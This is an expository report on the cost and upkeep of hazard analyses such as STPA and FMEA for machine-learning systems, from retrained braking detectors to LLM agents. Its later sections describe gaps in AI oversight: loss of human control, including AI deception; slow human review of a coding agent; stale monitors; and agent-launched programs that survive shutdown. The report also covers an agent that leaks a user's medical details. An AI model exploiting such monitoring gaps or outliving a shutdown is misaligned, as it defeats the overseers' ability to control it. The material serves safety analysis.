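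Prices per defect also ignore overlap between the methods. According to Boehm and Basili, peer reviews catch a median of about 60% of defects, and reviews, analysis tools and tests each catch different kinds. They ask whether a company using several methods is paying to remove the same defects three times. For the braking system, an STPA that mostly repeats what simulator tests would find adds little, even if it is cheap. But if the tests never include a driver who is already steering away, an STPA that finds that one case could justify its whole $45,000 cost.

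## What must be redone when a model is retrained or updated?

The $45,000 STPA in the break-even calculation covers one version of the braking system. If the company retrains the pedestrian detector every two weeks, it will produce 26 new versions a year, and repeating the whole analysis for each would cost almost $1.2 million. The team therefore has to work out which parts of the old analysis are still valid.

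### What survives a retraining

Retraining changes the detector's parameters but not the radar, the brakes, the driver or the losses people want to avoid. The table sorts the parts of the analysis by the kind of change that would invalidate them.

| Part of the analysis | Braking example | What would make it invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Death or serious injury; the car does not keep a safe distance | A new use, such as a city bus with standing passengers |
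| Control structure and control actions | The braking controller commands the brakes | A new function, such as steering around pedestrians |
| Unsafe control actions | No brake command when a pedestrian is less than four seconds ahead | A new function, or weaker brakes that make four seconds too short |
| Loss scenarios | The detector misses people pushing bicycles | New training data, which can cure one weakness and create another |
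| FMEA scores | Occurrence 4 for a missed pedestrian | Any retraining that changes the error rate |
| Operating conditions | The roads, weather and traffic that the team assumed | A new market or season, even if nobody touches the model |

The losses, control actions and most unsafe control actions in an STPA remain valid when the detector is retrained or updated, because they describe what the car has to do, whichever detector it uses. An FMEA of the same system is likely to become outdated sooner, since its priority numbers depend on how often the detector fails.

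Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the loss scenarios still hold. Suppose the test pictures show 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of them pushing bicycles. The old detector misses 70 people, including 10 with bicycles, and the new one misses 60, including 25 with bicycles. Overall accuracy rises from 93% to 94%, but the detector now misses half of the people with bicycles instead of a fifth. A team that required only 93% overall accuracy would approve the new version.

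Retraining can also weaken a safeguard elsewhere in the system. The braking demonstrator has a check that rejects pictures unlike those in its training data. If the engineers add snowy streets to that data and retrain the check as well, it will start to accept snowy pictures. The car can then brake for pedestrians in snow, but also for a snowman. The engineers can no longer assume in their hazard analysis that the check prevents ghost braking in snow.

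An update that adds a function requires more rework. If an update lets the software steer around pedestrians, the control structure gains a control action, and steering and braking can now conflict without any driver input. Even a new type of output can require the team to rework its argument that the system is safe, because the new output can be wrong in different ways. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vision system that switches from detecting whole objects to assigning every pixel to a category.

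### How a change impact analysis works

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires a change impact analysis when a modification affects an earlier phase of the work. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, quote the rule: the analysis has to determine which software modules the change affects and which earlier safety activities the team must repeat. For a retrained pedestrian detector, it could go like this:

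1. Describe the change. The engineers added 5,000 pictures of people with bicycles and left the camera, the brake module and the network's size alone.
2. Follow the links from the training data and the detector to every entry that depends on them, such as the scenario about bicycles and the FMEA row for missed pedestrians.
3. Decide whether each entry still holds, and run tests where the answer depends on how the new detector behaves.
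4. Correct the entries that no longer hold, and look for new ones.
5. Record what changed, what didn't and who decided.

Many companies keep the results of hazard analysis in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. According to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014), developers have traditionally checked the safety case by hand after a change. They check whether the evidence still supports each claim and whether the argument reflects new safety requirements, then review the argument's logic.

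Cheng and colleagues try to automate part of this for a close relative of the braking example, a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. They attach tags such as "braking distance" to each piece of evidence, so that a database query can find everything a change might affect. They also turn assumptions into formulas that a program can check. One assumption is that ghost braking is only a nuisance, because whatever is following the vehicle can always stop in time. Put simply, it requires:

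*distance to the vehicle behind ≥ longest braking distance of the vehicle behind*

Suppose the vehicles keep three metres apart and need at most two metres to stop. If the factory buys heavier vehicles that need four metres, the formula becomes false and the tool highlights the evidence in red. Ghost braking is now a safety problem, even though nobody has retrained the model.

The formulas can be used to check only the effects they describe. Cheng and colleagues reason that processing more pictures per second leaves the vehicle safe, because it can only shorten the distance the vehicle travels before it stops. They are right about the distance, but more pictures also give the detector more chances to see an obstacle that isn't there. They acknowledge that an argument can have gaps and suggest also repeating some of the tests.

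Their procedure has three possible outcomes. If all the evidence remains valid, the team updates the stored values and closes the task. If some of the evidence is no longer valid, the team tries to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If the argument no longer fits the system, people have to restructure the argument. The researchers built a prototype but did not report how much time it saved.

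### The cost of keeping links

All of this depends on links between the entries in the analysis and the parts, data and tests behind them. Car companies need such links anyway, because the safety standard ISO 26262 explicitly requires traceability throughout development (*Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis*, 2017).

The initial effort can be modest. An STPA with 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios has 400 entries. At three links per entry and one minute per link, the team would spend 20 hours entering the links and another 20 hours each time it reviewed them all. A missing link can be a bigger problem, because the check then skips an entry without anyone noticing.

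The engineers whom Borg and colleagues interviewed could usually tell how a change affected the source code, but found it harder to identify the affected requirements, specifications and test cases. One senior engineer recalled having to "hunt down key people" to find out what depended on what. Retraining makes these dependencies harder to trace because it can change the model without changing the source code, in which case a tool that compares two versions of the code would report no change. Engineers therefore have to trace the effects of retraining from the training data, the training settings and the test results.

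Buying software may not solve the problem. *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice*, by de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, reports 97 valid responses from people who work on safety-critical systems in 16 fields. Their most frequent complaint was insufficient tool support, and nobody reported a commercial tool that covered every type of document. But neither automation nor experience seemed to help much in avoiding difficulties.

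### A yearly budget

The cost of keeping an analysis up to date depends on four numbers:

*hours per year = retrainings × (hours per check + share needing rework × hours of rework)*

Suppose the braking team retrains 26 times a year, each check takes two person-hours, and one retraining in ten requires 40 person-hours of rework. The checks take 52 person-hours a year and the rework 104, for a total of 156. Repeating the 300-hour analysis after every retraining would take 7,800 person-hours, 50 times as many.

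That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the team already knows the system and would finish a second analysis faster than the first. If each repeat took 150 hours, the total would be 3,900 hours, still 25 times the hours needed for checking.

All the numbers in the budget are invented, so it helps to change them one at a time:

| Changed assumption | Hours per year |
|---|---|
| None | 156 |
| 52 retrainings instead of 26 | 312 |
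| Each check takes 4 hours | 208 |
| Each check takes two working days | 520 |
| Rework takes 80 hours | 260 |
| Rework means repeating the whole 300-hour analysis | 832 |
| No retraining needs rework | 52 |
| Half of the retrainings need rework | 572 |
| Every retraining needs rework | 1,092 |

The share of retrainings that need rework has the largest effect on the total, which it can raise from 52 hours to 1,092. The team also knows least about it at the start. The company can decide how often to retrain and can time a few checks in the first month, but if one retraining in ten needed rework, it would see only two or three cases in a year.

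The budget leaves out labelling new test pictures, running the simulator and maintaining the links. For some teams, these tasks could cost more than the check.

### Is two hours realistic?

We found no measured figure for the effort or cost of re-analysing a machine-learning system after retraining. The closest evidence comes from Borg and colleagues' interviews with 14 engineers in Sweden and India at a company that makes industrial control systems. The system in the study has over a million lines of code and dates back to the 1980s, and the study does not describe any machine learning in it. Before committing a change, developers fill in a form with questions such as which documents they need to modify and which tests they need to run.

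Borg and colleagues conclude that a developer does about one change impact analysis a week, at one to two hours each, or 50 to 100 hours a year. This seems to support the two-hour check, but the individual answers vary widely:

| Average time for one analysis | Engineers who gave this answer |
|---|---|
| Under an hour | 2 |
| 1–2 hours | 3 |
| 4–6 hours | 4 |
| 1–2 days | 3 |

Seven of these 12 answers are at least twice the upper end of the summary figure. If each analysis takes four to six hours, a typical answer, then one a week would take 200 hours a year or more. The yearly total could still be right if developers do fewer than one a week. One senior engineer estimated 20 a year for bug fixes, which would take 80 hours at four hours each.

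The interviewees gave all of these times from memory, and four of the 14 were not developers and estimated other people's time. The researchers also tried to measure the time from the company's records, from when a developer received an issue to when the first report arrived. None of the interviewees thought this reflected the work, because developers handle several issues at once. The analysis is also hard to separate from ordinary debugging. One developer said understanding a problem would take almost as long without the formal analysis.

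For the braking budget, it may be safer to assume five hours per check than two. That raises the total from 156 to 234 hours, still far less than repeated full analyses would take. If each check took two working days, the average with rework would be 20 hours per retraining, the same as for the update in the invented HAZOP.

### When the check wrongly passes a change

A careless check makes costs look lower than they should be. In the original example, 2.6 retrainings a year need rework. If the check misses one in five of these, about one version every two years goes without the rework it needs, and the recorded effort falls from 156 hours a year to 135. At $150 an hour, the company appears to save about $3,100 a year.

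Suppose each missed problem has a 1% chance of causing the $5 million accident. The expected loss is then $50,000 per missed problem, or $26,000 a year. Doubling the check to four hours would cost $7,800 a year. If this halved the number of missed problems, it would prevent $13,000 of expected losses a year and add about $1,600 of rework. The longer check would therefore be worth it at a 1% chance of an accident, but not at 0.5%.

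Small changes can also add up. If each retraining raises the share of people with bicycles that the model misses by 0.4 percentage points, and the team accepts any increase below one point, every version will pass, but after 26 retrainings the share will have risen by 10.4 points. The team can detect this by comparing each version with the one it originally analysed as well as with the previous one.

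A check on a retrained model can be correct for that model and still miss harm to another system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes an imaginary hospital that uses four AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarms, with looser limits for low-risk patients to reduce false alarms. The first supplier retrains its model on newer patients, following a plan it declared in advance, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it. The first supplier would find this problem only if its links extended to other companies' products.

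### What the rules ask for

Regulators in the United States and the European Union let companies do some of the work in advance. In the United States, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. According to FDA slides, the plan describes the planned modifications, gives a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

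The FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific modifications (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*), and the device's intended use has to stay the same (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For example, a company that sells a sepsis warning system for premature babies might plan to retrain it on recent data from similar wards, but it could not use the same plan to start selling the system for adults.

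Such a plan requires more work up front. In a made-up example, if the plan took 200 hours to write and each application it avoided would have taken 80, the company would save time overall starting with the third update. The plan reduces paperwork and waiting more than safety work, because the company still has to run the tests in the protocol for every update.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. These systems need a conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new one after a "substantial modification". CERRE explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes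 that the provider defined and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

CERRE is a think tank, and Apple and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the project behind its paper. Its examples show how hard it is to tell which updates require a new assessment. A retailer uses software to rank job applicants and regularly retrains it on the last 12 months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the retraining may slightly shift how well the software works for different groups of people. The retailer could also lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes the risk without altering the model or its data. CERRE considers both cases ambiguous and asks for official guidance with examples. Until companies have that guidance, they can't be sure whether a routine retraining will take a few hours or require a new assessment.

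In a new assessment, a company doesn't have to repeat tests for aspects that a modification leaves unaffected, according to the Commission's guide to product rules, which CERRE cites. The company has to show which aspects are unaffected, and a change impact analysis can provide that evidence.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, but keeps the rule on substantial modification. Systems already on the market by those dates generally fall under the law only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This could give companies a reason to delay a redesign, even one that would make the system safer.

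For cars, ISO 26262 requires traceability, which provides the links needed to check a change. Cheng and colleagues also cite ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a component failure, as an example of treating machine-learning safety as a continuous engineering process. They see speeding up that process as one of the main challenges.

### Can a written analysis keep up?

The STPA of the manufacturing process took three weeks, so a company that retrains every two weeks would have a new model before it finished a similar analysis. Sceptics can argue that the analysis would then describe a system that no longer exists. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 set of template safety arguments, gives them some support. It accepts ordinary procedures for changes to conventional components, but considers it "almost certain" that changes to machine-learning components need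 additional assurance and verification.

Keeping the document up to date can also turn into form-filling. One engineer told Borg and colleagues that newcomers fill in the answers just to move an issue through the process. Another said he could not tell whether his own answers were true. Motivation was the most common general challenge. In the braking budget, more than 23 of the 26 checks each year lead to no rework, so people could easily stop taking them seriously.

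The opposing argument is that a stable analysis makes fast updates safe, because it identifies what to test. *The missing link* (2021) presents a safety case for the software that perceives a car's surroundings. The safety case's structure depends on the task, such as detecting pedestrians, and stays the same whichever model performs it. After retraining the model, the team has to recheck the limits on how often it makes each kind of mistake. A program can then recalculate the claims that depend on those limits, and the team can reuse the same test data.

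This is a strong argument for the pedestrian detector, whose task doesn't change between versions, but the fixed test data is a weak point. If the engineers choose among 26 versions by their results on the same pictures, they will gradually favour models that happen to do well on those pictures. The measured error rate may then fall while the real one stays the same. The team needs fresh test pictures from time to time, and a budget that covers only analysis would leave out their cost.

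Rismani and colleagues describe the steps of STPA as a cycle that analysts repeat throughout a technology's life, and they list continued monitoring for new hazards among its benefits. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting a change analysis after incident reports, near-collisions, new regulations or changes to the factory. A team that checked its analysis only after retraining could miss a change in traffic or vehicles that had already made the analysis's assumptions wrong.

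## Can a large general-purpose model be analysed at a reasonable cost?

A pedestrian detector keeps the same task through every retraining, so most of its hazard analysis stays valid. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no fixed task. People may use it to translate a letter, diagnose a rash or run programs on a company's servers, and its developer can't list every use in advance. A team can still analyse a system that contains the model, but it first has to decide what that system includes.

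### Why the usual starting points fail

An FMEA needs a list of a system's parts and their functions. A team could list functions such as translating, writing code and answering medical questions, but users would soon find others. The team could instead list the layers of the neural network, but no single layer performs a function such as answering medical questions, so nobody could say how a fault in one layer would affect a patient.

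HAZOP needs a design intention for each part. The guide word "late" makes sense for a detection that should arrive within a tenth of a second, but an intention such as "be helpful and avoid harm" gives the team little to apply guide words to. Carlucci and colleagues did not use HAZOP because it assumes a clear design intention and isn't made for a system in which one part may work against the safeguards.

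In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) also objects that FMEA was developed for hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often, whereas software fails because of its design. This objection applies more strongly to an FMEA of the model itself than to an FMEA of the steps around it. The FMEA of a text-to-image system's training data worked without failure rates because each filter had a clear function.

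Khlaaf argues more broadly that nobody has defined the conditions under which a general model is supposed to work. Without that definition, the model has so many possible applications that she calls evaluating its risks "intractable".

Household robots that take spoken instructions have the same problem. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from 48 situations, such as a robot delivering hot soup while a child plays nearby. The program looks up relevant properties of the child and the delivery, then prompts a language model to combine them. In one resulting scenario, the child runs in front of the robot, which stops abruptly and spills the soup, scalding the child. The 48 situations produced 365 hazard scenarios, nearly eight for each. This is useful for exploring a situation, but nobody knows what share of possible instructions the original 48 represent.

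Regulation doesn't settle where to draw the boundary either. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what it means. The paper contrasts the most capable general-purpose models with nuclear and aerospace systems, whose failure modes engineers can specify and bound.

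### What to analyse instead

An analyst using STPA starts from losses and a control structure, so they don't need a complete list of functions, but they do need to draw a boundary. The table compares four possible boundaries.

| What the team analyses | What limits the work | What it can reuse | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threat, such as help with a cyberattack | One kind of loss and the routes to it | Lists of causes, and safeguards that also block other threats | Every other threat |
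| One deployment, such as a coding agent inside a company | Known users, tools and permissions | The control structure, for other threats in the same deployment | Customers and other deployments |
| The developer's safeguards and release process | A limited number of roles, rules and decisions | Most of the analysis, when a new model goes through the same process | What a particular user or product does with the model |
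| One product built on the model | A stated purpose, user group and set of tools | The developer's analysis of the model, and rules for shared tools | Other products and other uses of the same model |

A single threat can still be very broad. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a diagram built around one event, the loss of effective human control over a powerful AI agent. The causes include deception by the AI and rapid self-improvement, and the consequences extend to global catastrophe. Cyberattacks are easier to divide up because security specialists have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data. Carlucci and colleagues point out that no such catalogue or data exists for loss of control.

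*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) offers a set of prompts for finding such factors. An analyst examines the controller, the process it controls, and the sensors and actuators between them, looking for AI-related reasons why each might fail to keep the system safe. Other teams can reuse the prompts instead of starting from scratch. But the prompts cover only one simple control loop in operation, and Barrett and colleagues say they don't yet fully address several AI agents working together or AI that changes its own training.

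The boundary of an analysis is easier to define for a single deployment. Carlucci and colleagues draw theirs around the company that develops the coding agent. They count harm to the company, such as stolen code, as a loss, but treat any harm to society from that stolen code as part of a larger system that they don't analyse. This keeps the diagram small, but a government that relied on the analysis would miss the losses it cares about most.

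The developer's release process changes less often than its models, so an analysis of the process should stay valid for longer. Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA, a method related to STPA for analysing early design documents, to a description they compiled from companies' published safety rules and legislation. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents gave someone the authority to let staff use a model before its audit was complete, but named nobody with the authority to restrict its use again. The company may have such a person without having said so publicly, which an employee could check quickly.

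A new model can still undermine safeguards that nobody has changed. Carlucci and colleagues describe monitors that engineers tuned to the previous model's behaviour, which are out of date as soon as the company switches models. The team can keep the control structure, but it has to review the scenarios that depend on those monitors.

A team analysing a single product can write much more specific requirements. Khlaaf proposes that developers define an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. A company could specify that its assistant answers billing questions from adult customers and has no access to medical records. The analysis is valid only as long as something enforces those limits. For a chatbot that the public can ask about anything, a realistic domain would be almost as broad as the model's abilities.

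What to analyse therefore depends on who is doing the analysis. A company that builds a billing assistant can analyse that product. The model's developer can't analyse every product its customers build, so it learns more by studying its own release process and a few serious threats. Each also has to write down what it expects of the other. If the developer assumes that the product filters out private data, and the product's builder assumes that the model does, neither analysis covers a leak.

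### Mylius's case that STPA is affordable

Simon Mylius argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that developers of the most capable models could adopt STPA at modest cost. They could start with one or two people and one threat, reuse much of the result, and give some of the work to language models.

His evidence for starting small is an early trial at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time on an STPA for five months. Finding the defects they identified earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The trial took about 350 person-hours if each engineer spent one day a week on it, or about 880 if each worked half-time. Even the lower figure is more than the 300 person-hours for the STPA of a manufacturing process. At $150 an hour, the trial would have cost roughly $53,000 to $132,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

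However, the trial concerned the reliability of Google's services, not an AI model, and its claimed benefit is as hard to verify as other claims about prevented accidents.

Limiting the analysis to one threat saves less time than it might seem. Mylius says that the team still needs a detailed control structure and sets priorities only when it looks for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas report that most of the time goes into learning how the system works. If that holds, a team that analyses only one threat out of ten will save far less than nine-tenths of the hours.

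That same fixed cost makes reuse attractive. Suppose the analysis of the first threat takes 400 person-hours and the company then analyses four more. The total depends on how much of the first analysis carries over:

| Share of the first analysis that carries over | Hours for each later threat | Total for five threats | Average per threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 20% | 320 | 1,680 | 336 |
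| 60% | 160 | 1,040 | 208 |
| 80% | 80 | 720 | 144 |

Nobody has measured how much of one hazard analysis of a general-purpose model can be reused in another. The share is probably highest for different threats to the same deployment, because the people, tools and permissions stay the same. It should be lower across products. For example, an analysis of a customer seeking help with a cyberattack would centre on account checks and filters, while one of a coding agent damaging its developer's servers would centre on code review and access rights. Mylius recommends analysing more threats to find out how much carries over.

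He also suggests that companies share common elements such as definitions and standard control actions. Carmakers did something similar with AUTOSAR, a shared design for electronic controllers, and reported lower development costs. A shared template could save each company some work at the start, but it could also lead them all to miss the same hazards.

Third, Mylius argues that STPA divides the analysis into small, traceable tasks that a language model can help with. He acknowledges that other systematic methods share this advantage, and cites a review that calls the use of language models for safety arguments experimental until further research shows that it works.

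Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios for their 22 unsafe control actions. They found these far too detailed for such a simple diagram, so they used a second copy of the model to group them into about 30 general types, such as "feedback arrives late". They also had to verify the 250 scenarios, which would take 13 to 42 hours at three to ten minutes each.

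The choice of language model also affects what the analysis finds. Tetteh and colleagues ran their STPA tool on a description of the tool itself to test whether it would find eight principles for governing such tools, including logging every call to a language model. A pair of strong models found all eight and a weaker pair found only three, even though their instructions already contained the principles.

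Mylius answers the objection that STPA needs too many people by arguing that the effort should be in proportion to the possible harm, and that late fixes cost far more than early ones. The first argument is sound, because a possible loss of hundreds of millions of dollars can justify a large analysis under the break-even test. The second assumes that fixes cost steeply more the later they are made, but Menzies and colleagues did not find such a rise in the 171 projects they studied.

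On the lack of expertise, Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough for a trial within a few weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's trial supports this for people who take part in an analysis, but not for those who lead one. An AI company without safety engineers would probably have to hire a facilitator, an option Mylius mentions without estimating its cost.

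Mylius does not say how many hours his own analysis took, either in the paper or in a talk about it, *STPA & AI Control* (Mylius, 2025). He recommends a pilot in which a company tracks the cost and compares the results with the hazards it already knows about. No AI company appears to have published such a pilot as of December 2026. In the closest follow-up, Carlucci and colleagues modelled an imaginary company from public documents, and they also report no hours.

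### What might one deployment cost?

Their counts allow a rough estimate. The control structure has seven control actions. A software engineer can stop the agent, instruct it and change its permissions. The oversight team can stop the agent or replace its output. The agent can write code and run commands on a computer. The 22 unsafe control actions were derived from these seven, and include one in which the oversight team stops the agent only after the agent has done harm.

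The STPA of a text-to-image system's training data also identified 22 unsafe control actions and took 10 to 12 hours. Adding 13 to 42 hours to check the scenarios brings this to 23 to 54 hours. If the analysis itself is again between a quarter and half of all the work, the total, including time spent learning about the system, is about 50 to 200 person-hours.

The number of control actions is small only because each one is broad. "Run commands", for example, includes deleting files, installing programs and sending data over the internet. Splitting it into ten kinds of command would add nine control actions and 36 questions. If a company's own diagram had three times as many control actions and the work grew in proportion, the estimate would rise to between 150 and 600 person-hours, or $22,500 to $90,000.

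The hourly rate in this estimate comes from one analyst working on a different kind of system, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. It also covers only one version of one deployment. Still, the estimate suggests that cost alone is a weak reason for a large developer not to attempt the analysis.

### Agents with many tools

An agent is a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools, such as a calendar, an email account or a program that runs code. Each tool adds at least one control action, and an STPA involves four questions about each control action, so 30 tools lead to at least 120 questions. That number is manageable, but combinations of tools are a larger problem, because tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous when used together.

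*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. It has three tools, which list events, change events and send emails. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why. Every tool has worked correctly, but the agent has told them about the treatment.

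To find such cases one by one, a team would have to consider the order in which the agent uses its tools. Three tools form six ordered pairs, and 30 tools form 870. Longer sequences add many more possibilities.

Doshi and colleagues avoid most of this work by writing rules about data. They adapt STPA to find the losses that matter to the user and to other people, then turn the resulting requirements into rules that a program can enforce. One rule bars private data from an email to someone who isn't entitled to see it. The same rule would cover a new messaging tool if its supplier labelled it as able to send data outside the company. They propose at least three kinds of label: what a tool can do, how confidential its data is, and whether its output can be trusted. With three labels per tool, 30 tools would need 90 labels, compared with 870 pairs of tools to analyse.

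They tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent. A checking program quickly found ways for private data to leak when the model had no rules. After they added the rules, the program found no leaks among the sequences it searched, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They had not yet built the rules into a working agent. A wrong label would still let private data leak, and a team would need to know that privacy was at stake before it could write the rules.

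The analysed agent was chosen for its narrow scope, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent with a very wide scope. The approach supports analysing one product at a time. It would be much less help with an agent that can install any tool it finds.

### Several agents together

Companies are also starting to connect agents to each other. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe a personnel agent that processes a new employee and coordinates with one agent that sets up computer access and another that arranges pay. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

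If each of ten agents can send messages to all the others, an analyst has 90 one-way links to examine. If one of the ten acts as a coordinator and the others communicate only through it, there are 18. A company can therefore greatly reduce the work of analysis by restricting communication in this way, though every task then depends on the coordinator.

Going through the links would reveal some of the six failure modes that Reid and colleagues list, such as messages that lose information on the way, but could miss others. Agents built on similar models may all make the same mistake, so an agent that checks another's work may approve its error. Agents may also reinforce each other's errors until they agree on a wrong answer. The analyst has to add an entry for the model they share and look at the group as a whole to find these failures. Reid and colleagues also assume that one organisation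 controls all the agents, which leaves out agents from different companies that bargain or compete.

Software can check some of the connections very cheaply. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that examines agent workflows, which are fixed plans that determine which agent or tool acts next, before anyone runs them. In one real case, a step that checked the results always sent them back for more analysis, and the resulting endless loop ran up a bill of $47,000.

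The program turns the workflow into a graph and looks for known patterns of error, such as a loop with no exit. It takes 0.7 seconds per workflow, so it could check 10,000 in about two hours. On a set of 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions, 91% of its warnings were right and it found 84% of the faults. It also found 36 previously unknown faults in real workflows.

This is a good first filter, but it replaces only part of a hazard analysis. The program needs a workflow fixed in advance, so it can't follow an agent that chooses its own next step. Chen and colleagues also excluded faults in the models themselves from their study. The calendar agent would probably pass, because its steps are in a sensible order and the harm comes from what it writes in the email.

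### Would tests and monitoring be a better use of the money?

Sceptics can argue that an AI company should instead spend the money on testing what its models can do, monitoring them in use and preparing for incidents. A test shows how a model behaves, whereas an STPA produces a list of things that might happen. Monitoring can catch problems that nobody thought of, and the ability to shut a system down helps whatever the cause. Tests can also shorten an analysis. If a model can't write a working cyberattack, the team can set aside the scenarios that depend on one, at least until the next version.

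Reid and colleagues partly support this view. They think too little is known about how language models behave to rely on any single method, so they recommend simulations, deliberate attempts to make the agents fail, and a gradual increase in real use with people monitoring the results. But they identify the failure modes first and then choose tests to fit them.

Advocates of hazard analysis also give this as their main reply. According to Mylius, an STPA shows where safety depends on a model lacking some ability, so the company knows what to test. Where a controller lacks feedback, the company needs monitoring, and some unsafe control actions require an emergency procedure. Test results and incidents in turn show whether the scenarios in the analysis were realistic.

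According to Carlucci and colleagues, people review the coding agent's suspicious activity about 30 minutes after a session ends, and some sessions last for hours. The oversight team may therefore be too late to stop the agent, and a test of the model's abilities would not reveal this. The company would have to measure the time from an alert to a shutdown. In another of their scenarios, the shutdown works, but programs the agent started keep running. A team that had never considered this might practise its emergency procedure and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

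The reply shows that a company needs some analysis before it can choose its tests, but not that it needs a full STPA. Experts can name several serious threats in an afternoon, and the company can start testing for those while the analysis continues. It can also record what its agents do and limit their permissions before it has a list of unsafe control actions. Mylius presents STPA as a complement to these measures and accepts that other systematic methods might find similar problems.

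A company that does the analysis will also need monitoring data to decide which findings to act on first. Carlucci and colleagues left the hazards they identified unranked because only the developers have the incident histories and monitoring records needed to judge how likely each one is.
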